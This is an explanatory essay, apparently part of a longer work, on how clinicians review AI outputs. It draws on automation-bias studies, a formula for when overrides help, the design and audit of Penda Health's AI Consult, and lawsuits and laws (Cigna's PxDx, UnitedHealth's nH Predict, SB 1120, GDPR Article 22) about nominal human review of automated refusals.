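*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that human–AI combinations did better on average than humans alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Many hospitals assume that a clinician and an AI together will outperform either alone, which this result does not support. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. Adding the AI tended to help when the humans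 were better than the AI, but adding the human tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

Newer clinical studies mostly fit this pattern:

| Study | Clinicians unaided | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 16 points above the unaided group |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5%, calculated from their counts |
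| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | Comparison group | 12.2 points above the unaided group | 80%, better than every group of radiologists |

The figures for the trial by Goh and colleagues come from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 in a later trial by the same group scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and they didn't automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. The same was true in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, whether physicians consulted the AI before or after forming their own view. In both cases, they still did better than physicians using conventional resources.

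The AI-alone results don't mean that the software could have replaced the clinician at the bedside, because people had already gathered the history, selected the images and written the case. In practice, the model's answer depends on what a clinician notices and types in.

### When an override improves the result

An override helps when the machine is wrong and the reviewer has a better answer. It does harm when the machine was right. The balance between the two depends on how accurate the system is to begin with:

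Final accuracy = p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × r

Human review raises accuracy only if *r* ÷ *s* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the system's answers that are right, *s* is the share of those right answers that the reviewer replaces with a wrong one, and *r* is the share of the system's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects.

In the CORA study, CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those 644, about 10%. Of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, they ended with the right answer in 31, about 34%. They were thus roughly three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. But CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so that ratio would have had to exceed seven for the physicians to improve on its accuracy. Their final decisions were less accurate than CORA's own answers, even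 though they judged its advice with some discernment.

If the same physicians had reviewed a system that was right only 70% of the time, and had behaved the same way, their review would have raised accuracy to about 73%. CORA running on GPT-5 scored 93% on a larger set of these questions. Reviewers of that version would need to be about 13 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a correct answer to a wrong one, just to keep accuracy from falling. Useful overrides become harder as the software improves, because a larger share of the reviewer's disagreements will be with correct answers.

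The formula counts every mistake equally, but some medical mistakes do more harm than others. A dermatologist who wrongly overrules the AI on ten harmless rashes and catches one melanoma it missed lowers the accuracy score but may do more good than harm. A hospital that wants to know whether its overrides help should therefore record how each one affected the patient, as well as whether the reviewer or the AI was right.

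In the CORA study, physicians resisted wrong answers best when they found no support for those answers in the sources. An override is also more likely to help when the clinician has information the system lacks, such as a patient's earlier scan or a relative's test result. A hunch about the same text or image the software analysed is a weaker reason to override. In the tumour-cell experiment, though, experts would have done better overall if they had kept their first estimates instead of making the 67 changes that brought them into agreement with the AI.

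### How much expertise protects

Experience gave the radiologists in the mammography experiment some protection. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

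But the very experienced mammogram readers still lost almost 37 percentage points of accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. The physicians in Pakistan made more mistakes with faulty advice despite their 20 hours of AI training. Their trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced this effect, but the training clearly didn't eliminate it.

A doctor who trusts her own judgement will reject some good advice as well as some bad. In the CORA study, physicians who had started with a wrong answer failed to adopt CORA's right one in 61 of 171 decisions. Seniority alone is therefore a poor criterion for choosing a reviewer. An organisation would learn more by testing how well candidates can tell right machine outputs from wrong ones.

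### What test cases leave out

Most randomised evidence on language models comes from written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. Participants can't examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, all ways clinicians catch mistakes in practice.

In laboratory studies, a participant's mistake has no consequences for anyone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which describes face-matching experiments, suggests that people may agree with an AI more readily when they have little incentive to scrutinise it. If so, laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias.

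These studies could also underestimate the effect for other reasons. Researchers planted errors in 30% of the main set of mammograms and in half of the cases in Pakistan. Participants who meet that many errors have much more reason to become suspicious than a radiologist whose software has been right for weeks, and who may be reading late at night with a full list. An editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues, which AuntMinnieEurope quotes, warned that the usual time pressures on clinicians are likely to compound such errors.

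Vignettes also don't measure what happens to a patient after the reviewer answers. A wrong diagnosis may do no harm if the treatment is the same or the patient returns the next day, and a correct one does not help if the pharmacy has run out of the drug. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial found better diagnoses and treatment plans on paper, but its 9,347 patients were too few to show whether patients recovered more often as a result.

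## Setting up and checking the review

Reviewers will sometimes accept a wrong answer however the review is set up, but an organisation controls many of the conditions that affect how often they do. It has to choose the reviewer, set the threshold, fix the reading order, decide what the reviewer sees and allow enough time. It then has to define what happens when the reviewer and the software disagree, record each decision and audit the results.

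Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, faced most of these choices when it built its tool, AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes those choices in unusual detail. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded that study and employed some of its authors.

### Choose the reviewer

The treating clinician usually has the authority to decide, and can examine the patient again or ask about something missing from the record. A separate reviewer, such as a pharmacist who checks flagged prescriptions for a whole hospital, gets more practice at judging flags but often sees only the record. Penda left every decision with the clinical officer treating the patient.

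WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit where it helped that the person checking the alert was with the patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A reviewer reading the notes in another building couldn't have listened to the boy's chest.

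A hospital can test candidates for the reviewer role on old cases with known answers, using a mix of right and wrong outputs from the software. It should count both the wrong outputs each candidate catches and the right ones they reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every mistake. The person it appoints needs a trained deputy and permission to overrule the software without asking a manager.

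### Set the threshold

Penda found in live testing that the tool's usability depended heavily on its alert thresholds, because clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too readily.

AI Consult uses a language model, so Penda set its thresholds through written instructions and examples. Penda's staff wanted a red alert whenever vital signs were missing, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Asking for this information was reasonable, but requiring all of it would have meant too drastic a change in clinicians' documentation, so Penda relaxed the rule.

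The tool can also run in shadow mode, where it logs its alerts without showing them to anyone. Penda used this to see what the tool would have flagged for clinicians who didn't have it. A hospital could run new software this way for a few weeks before launch, count the flags at several thresholds, and check how many in a sample are right.

### Fix the reading order

| Order | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
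|---|---|---|
| The reviewer judges first, then sees the output | The software can't influence the first judgement, and the hospital can record it | Reviewers may stick to a wrong first answer |
| The reviewer sees the output at once | A correct output directs attention from the start | Reviewers may adopt the software's mistakes |
| The reviewer judges first and sees the output only on disagreement | Fewer interruptions | Nothing appears when both are wrong |

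Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output together with the image. The others had to record a provisional answer before seeing the output, and could then revise it.

Radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output rarely changed it, and they agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They took no longer over the task, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Radiologists who saw the output immediately were only marginally more accurate, even though the AI outperformed the participants, because they also adopted some of its mistakes. The order made little difference for findings that the researchers considered critical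 or life-threatening.

The researchers had deliberately chosen many images on which experts disagreed, which gave the AI more room to sway people than routine X-rays might.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave written cases to 70 US physicians. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others answered first. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, against 82% for those who answered first, a difference chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis afterwards improved this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

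Participants took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

The trial also showed that the AI was more likely to repeat a physician's diagnoses if it received them before doing its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second and 3% of the time when it went first. Physicians who read such an analysis may mistake repetition of their own answer for confirmation. A hospital can avoid this by having the software complete and save its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

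Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend that radiologists read scans first. One of them worked on a Duke University study of an AI tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. The tool helped experts find subtle spots but often mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous.

The experiments don't establish whether reviewers should generally read the case before or after seeing the software's output. Reading the case first protects them from the software's mistakes, but they benefit less from its correct advice, and that loss matters more as the software becomes more accurate than they are. Reading first suits decisions where the reviewer has good evidence of their own and a wrong output could do serious harm. With urgent scans, the flag has to come first, but the department can hide further output, such as the suspected location of a bleed, until the radiologist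 has looked at the scan.

Neither experiment tested showing the software's output only when it disagrees with the reviewer. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, reviewers will soon learn that silence means the software agrees, so when both make the same mistake, the reviewer may feel the answer has been confirmed. Silence can also leave reviewers unsure whether the check has finished. An early version of AI Consult showed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added a green tick to show that the check was done.

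Some designs force reviewers to pause. Fogliato and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people had to request the AI's advice or wait while a deliberately slow program loaded it. These measures improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but decisions took longer. Clinicians in a busy clinic may also not request the advice. The first version of AI Consult worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

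### Decide what the reviewer sees

The reviewer should be able to open the original evidence, such as the scan, the laboratory result or the cited paper, from the same screen as the flag. Otherwise, the software's own description of the evidence is the easiest thing to check. The screen should also show which information was missing when the software ran.

Explanations and citations had mixed effects in the experiments described earlier. Showing uncertainty looks more promising, since accuracy ratings and traffic-light signals improved physicians' scores in one trial. A confidence score alone is weaker protection. In the dog X-ray experiment, every radiologist could see the AI's confidence in each finding, but those who saw it right away still relied too much on wrong advice.

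The hospital should also check confidence scores against its own cases. If the software marks 200 outputs as 90% certain, about 180 should be right. If only 140 are, the hospital should correct the displayed score or remove it. Reviewers may find a figure such as "7 in 10 flags of this kind were right here last year" easier to use, as long as staff keep it up to date.

### Allow enough time

Suppose software flags 400 prescriptions a day for a hospital pharmacist, who needs 3 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 20 hours. One pharmacist with 6 hours for the task has 54 seconds per flag, which may not be enough time to open the patient's record.

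In this invented hospital, 40 of the 400 flags mark a true problem. Another 150 warn that a patient may already be taking the same drug, and only two of those are among the 40. The hospital has several options:

| Option | Flags a day | Pharmacists | Time per flag | True problems no longer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 400 | 1 | 54 seconds | 0 |
| Raise the threshold | 120 | 1 | 3 minutes | 12 |
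| Add three pharmacists | 400 | 4 | 3 minutes 36 seconds | 0 |
| Drop the duplicate-drug flags | 250 | 1 | 86 seconds | 2 |
| Drop them and add one pharmacist | 250 | 2 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 2 |

A hurried pharmacist will let some dangerous prescriptions through and stop some sound ones. Four pharmacists each have enough time, but two of them may decide similar cases differently, and the hospital has to pay all four.

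Raising the threshold removes 280 flags, which gives one pharmacist enough time to review the rest. Twelve of the removed flags mark true problems, which will reach patients unless someone notices them another way. The software gave these problems low scores, and they may include unusual cases.

If the hospital drops the duplicate-drug flags, it misses only two problems a day, but they are always of the same kind. A patient taking the same blood thinner under two brand names would never get a review. If a double dose could kill, missing those two problems might do more harm than missing the 12 that a higher threshold would miss. The hospital therefore needs to know what the lost flags would have found, as well as how many it would lose.

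Dropping the class and adding one pharmacist comes close to 3 minutes per flag with half the staff of the four-pharmacist option. A simple automatic rule that blocks duplicate blood thinners could cover the worst of the remaining gap.

### Define what happens on disagreement

The simplest rule is that the reviewer's decision stands. AI Consult follows this rule. A clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then leave the diagnosis or prescription unchanged. This avoids delays and makes clear who decided, but nobody checks a mistaken override until later.

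A hospital could instead require a second reviewer for a few serious disagreements with the software, such as when the first reviewer rejects a high-scoring flag for a potentially fatal dose. Requiring one for every disagreement would fail in the pharmacy example, because even a pharmacist who made no mistakes would reject 360 flags a day. The hospital should specify these serious cases in advance, since reviewers may be less inclined to ask a colleague once they have committed to an answer. It also needs a safe default until the second reviewer responds, such as withholding the drug if a short delay would do no harm.

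The reviewer must learn of the disagreement before anyone acts. Penda first considered running AI Consult when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take it back. Penda instead made the tool run each time a clinician finished an important part of the notes. It also coached clinicians who usually wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. When heavy use slowed the alerts, Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under 3 seconds.

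### How AI Consult worked in practice

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell marked advice that clinicians could open or ignore, and a red alert interrupted them. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

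Besides the falls in diagnostic and treatment errors already described, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in choosing tests. The benefit for diagnosis amounted to about one error avoided in every 18 visits. Errors remained common, even when the tool's last signal was green:

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in choosing tests |
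|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. According to the raters, a clinician who took a green tick as proof of a correct diagnosis would have been wrong about one time in five.

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. At first, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits, whether the clinician could see the alerts or the tool was only logging them in shadow mode. Managers and respected colleagues then began coaching clinicians, and Penda showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

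Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but didn't fall in the group without it. Clinicians had received no advice in a visit before that first response, so the drop suggests they were avoiding some mistakes on their own.

Rewarding people for clearing red alerts is risky because, besides correcting a mistake, they can clear an alert by accepting bad advice or rewording the notes. One clinician complained that the tool kept marking injections red even after the notes said that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The independent ratings make it unlikely that clinicians were merely doing whatever cleared the alerts, though the raters, like the tool, saw only the notes.

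The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap widened as the tool gave more responses. In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians in that trial had no added incentive to follow the tool, which may help explain why they seldom followed its red alerts in full.

That trial found no clear effect on treatment failure, but it was designed to detect a halving, from 2% of patients to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A single hospital therefore has little chance of judging its review process by patient outcomes alone, and has to examine the decisions themselves.

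### Record the decision

During the first weeks of Penda's study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Penda's reviewers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the tool didn't yet record acknowledgements and its red alerts didn't always appear.

A later reader can reconstruct a decision only if the record shows what the reviewer could have known at the time:

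| What to record | What a later reader can establish |
|---|---|
| The data the software received, and when | Whether an important result was missing |
| The software version, settings, instructions and threshold | Whether a change to the system affected the output |
| The exact output | What the software advised |
| When the output appeared, and whether the reviewer opened it | Whether it could have influenced the decision |
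| The reviewer's name, role and first judgement, if the process asks for one | Who decided, and whether they changed their mind |
| The final decision, its time, the reason and the evidence consulted | What the reviewer relied on |
| Any second opinion, override or later correction | How the disagreement ended |

The hospital should save the output itself, since a language model may answer differently if someone runs it again. It should also log who had access to the tool. In the later Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, and anyone relying on a staff list alone would have put them in the wrong group.

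Software can capture most of these details automatically, but only the reviewer can supply the reason. Spending 10 seconds writing a reason for each of 400 flags takes 67 minutes, almost a fifth of the pharmacist's 6 hours. Asking for a reason only when the reviewer overrides the software could save time, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A fairer design asks for a reason after every high-stakes decision and after a random sample of the rest, whichever way the reviewer decided.

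### Audit whether people are deciding

Someone other than the reviewers should run the audit, and the hospital should decide beforehand which results would make it retrain staff, change the threshold or switch the software off.

**Time per case** can reveal decisions that nobody could have considered properly. If a pharmacist approves a prescription 4 seconds after opening it, they probably haven't read a ten-page record. Averages can hide rushed decisions, so auditors should look at the spread of times for each reviewer and each kind of case. One pharmacist might average 54 seconds over 400 flags by spending 20 seconds on each of 300 easy ones and 2.6 minutes on each of the other 100. Another with the same average might spend 54 seconds on every flag and rush the harder ones. A long time is weaker evidence of care, because the reviewer may have been interrupted.

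**The agreement rate** is easy to calculate and easy to misread. Two invented departments each review 1,000 outputs and agree with the software on 970:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the software | 20 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewers corrected | 16 | 30 |
| Right outputs they changed to wrong ones | 14 | 0 |
| Agreement with the software | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong final decisions | 18 | 270 |

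The agreement rate doesn't measure whether the reviewers or the software were right. A department with good software and attentive reviewers can have the same rate as one with poor software and reviewers who miss nine mistakes out of ten. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, as is one reviewer who agrees with the software far more often than colleagues with similar cases.

In **a blind second reading**, another qualified person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. If first reviewers agree with the software's output much more often than blind readers do, the output is probably influencing them. Auditors then have to establish whether this influence helps, by checking the cases where the two readers disagreed against later test results or by asking a panel.

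Second readers are an imperfect standard. When two physicians rated the same Penda visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Auditors should measure how often two blind readers disagree before they attribute a difference to a software error.

**Inserting flags known to be wrong** directly tests whether a reviewer catches mistakes. The hospital should tell staff that it uses such tests without saying which cases they are. It must also make sure that no test can affect a patient, for example by using invented patients and stopping the case before anyone acts on it. The tests should resemble the software's real mistakes and remain rare, so that reviewers don't become unusually alert. Some test cases should contain correct but surprising flags, to identify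 reviewers who reject flags too readily. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 51% to 91%.

**Samples of unflagged cases** are the only one of these checks that looks for problems the software missed. Auditors should choose them at random and have a qualified person read them in full. Suppose they read 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be:

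Chance of no errors in 300 cases = (1 − *p*)^300

If 1% of unflagged cases contain a missed problem, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore just compatible with a rate of about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. In a hospital with 10,000 unflagged cases a month, that could mean 100 missed problems a month. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives roughly the highest rate compatible with the sample, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. The true rate could be higher still if the auditors overlook some errors.

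Penda's early safety audit shows how much can depend on who reviews the cases. Its own quality team examined 100 randomly selected cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 with enough documentation to assess. By the calculation above, the true rate could still have been about 3%. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had a panel of trained physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel identified actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's 99 cases would have been less than one in a thousand, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The tool or its use may have changed between the two reviews, or the panel may have judged harm more strictly than Penda's team.

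## When approval is only a formality

An audit can reveal that reviewers approve almost everything within seconds. The best-documented allegations of such quick approval concern US health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and some insurers promise the same in their plan documents. If the doctor signs without looking at the patient's record, the software that selected the claim for refusal has in practice made the decision.

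### Cigna's PxDx system

In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test because of persistent bone pain. It confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. In a letter signed by one of its medical directors, the company told him the test was not medically necessary.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe how Cigna produced such refusals. Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software compared claims with this list, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", and flagged the mismatches. Medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

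According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours.

Former Cigna executives said that an ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refused claim. That is less than the executives' estimate for a full review, so the savings depended on skipping it.

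Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. The company did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

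### The lawsuit against Cigna

Cigna members sued in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna's physician reviewers used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". The plaintiffs therefore accept that physicians took part, and the dispute is about what the physicians did. They argue that Cigna's plans promised a decision by a medical director and that California law required one by a competent licensed professional.

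The only factual finding so far favours Cigna. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found no genuine dispute that three of the six named plaintiffs never had their claims reviewed through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal generates a separate letter, and no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. The three could still sue over the refusals, but not over the use of PxDx.

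Drozd let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). At that stage a judge mostly assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors failed to review anything.

By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides asked the court to set 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action. In an earlier order, the court scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

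### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The second dispute concerns Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Private companies run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the parent of one such insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of patients and other members sued the companies, alleging that they used the tool in place of doctors to refuse coverage.

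UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the companies do not use the tool to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

No court has decided who is right. Federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but the judge allowed claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the contract claims concern whether it kept that promise. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins postponed deciding whether nH Predict made coverage determinations.

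The same order is useful to anyone who has to investigate a suspected formality, because Elkins considered which documents could help to answer that question. She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over:

- its policies and staff training from before and after it adopted the tool
- documents on the tool's design goals, including whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- the savings it expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth
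- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend care, including medical directors
- what its internal AI review board wrote about the tool

Elkins did not require the source code or the data behind it. A reviewer's freedom to disagree depends more on training, targets and pay than on how the model calculates its prediction. She also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but stricter policies applied by people could have had the same effect.

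The plaintiffs also claim that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review they were paying for. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they tried to stop UnitedHealth from answering this claim with a late defence based on federal regulators' role in setting premiums. Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September 2026 and asked both sides to propose new deadlines, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but those dates may change.

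### California's rule on refusals

California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to refuse or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that rule. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, added rules for software.

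Under SB 1120, an AI system or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. The professional who decides must review and consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's clinical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds cannot have considered these for each patient. The law sets no minimum review time, but because it specifies what the reviewer must consider, a refusal signed without review is easier to challenge.

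It also covers reviews done after treatment, as Cigna's were. An insurer that refuses a request must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A medical director who signed 60,000 refusals in a month would struggle to answer the doctors' calls.

SB 1120 targets refusals because wrong refusals and wrong approvals harm different people. If the software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses some money and has a strong reason to correct the system. If it wrongly refuses one, the patient pays for the scan or goes without, and the insurer saves money unless the patient appeals. Wrong approvals can also hurt patients, since unnecessary tests and operations carry risks, but a treating doctor has at least examined the patient and recommended the care.

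Automatic approvals appear to be lawful. The list of things software may not do does not include approving requests. The law separately allows an insurer's staff to approve requests and does not state that they need a licence. One sentence could be read to prohibit automatic approvals, because it reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, and an approval could count as one. But that sentence refers back to the older rule, which concerns only refusals and changes. Applying it to approvals would also make patients wait for care that nobody disputes.

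Software that only approves requests can still influence which ones are refused. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, and its software approves 700 at once and sends the other 300 to a doctor. The doctor knows the software did not approve any of the 300. If she refuses 290, the software probably sorted the requests into approvals and refusals before she saw them. The insurer can test this by adding to her queue some requests that the software would have approved, without telling her which they are.

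Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas are among the other states with similar laws, having enacted legislation on insurers' use of AI in 2025, according to the American Medical Association. Maryland's insurance commissioner must receive quarterly information on whether AI was used in adverse decisions, which could help regulators find another system like PxDx without waiting for a leak.

### Medicare's rules

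State laws like SB 1120 generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, which federal rules govern. Since 2024, those rules have required plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

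In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must first assess the patient's current condition. For example, if software predicts a 14-day stay for a woman recovering from a broken hip and she still can't stand on day 14, the plan must give her condition more weight than the prediction.

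In January 2026, CMS began using AI in traditional Medicare as well, through a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies screen requests for selected services, such as implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. As in California, the requirement for a human decision applies to refusals, so a licensed clinician must make any decision that Medicare should not pay.

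The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, so they benefit from the refusals that their own clinicians are supposed to check. A clinician's licence doesn't remove that financial pressure. CMS would have to check a sample of refusals and compare how often each clinician departs from the software's recommendation.

### The European test

Under EU law, a decision can still count as automated even if a person signed it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

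European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone routinely apply the software's output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In the 2023 SCHUFA credit case (C-634/21), described earlier, the CJEU extended the rule to whoever supplies the score if the lender "draws strongly" on it, but the court gave no percentage for how strong that reliance must be.

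The judgment did not concern health care, but its reasoning could be applied there. Suppose a European insurer buys predictions of how long patients will need rehabilitation, and its staff end coverage on the predicted day in 950 of 1,000 cases. The prediction plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score, so the company that sells it may be making a decision under Article 22. That argument would be much weaker if staff read the notes and extended coverage for 300 of the 1,000 patients.

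Approval comes closer to being a formality when a hospital score determines which patients get a specialist appointment, especially if nobody reads the referrals of those who score too low. A flag on a head scan is a poor example, because a radiologist reads the scan whether or not the software flags it.

The test can cause problems even when the software is accurate. Reviewers may follow a score in 97% of cases because it is nearly always right, but the CJEU considered how strongly the lender relied on the score, without asking whether that reliance was justified. An organisation with such software needs evidence that its reviewers considered each case, including those where they agreed with it.

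In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU expanded what people can demand once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles used, in terms she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A patient whose coverage ended because of a predicted recovery time could make the same argument.

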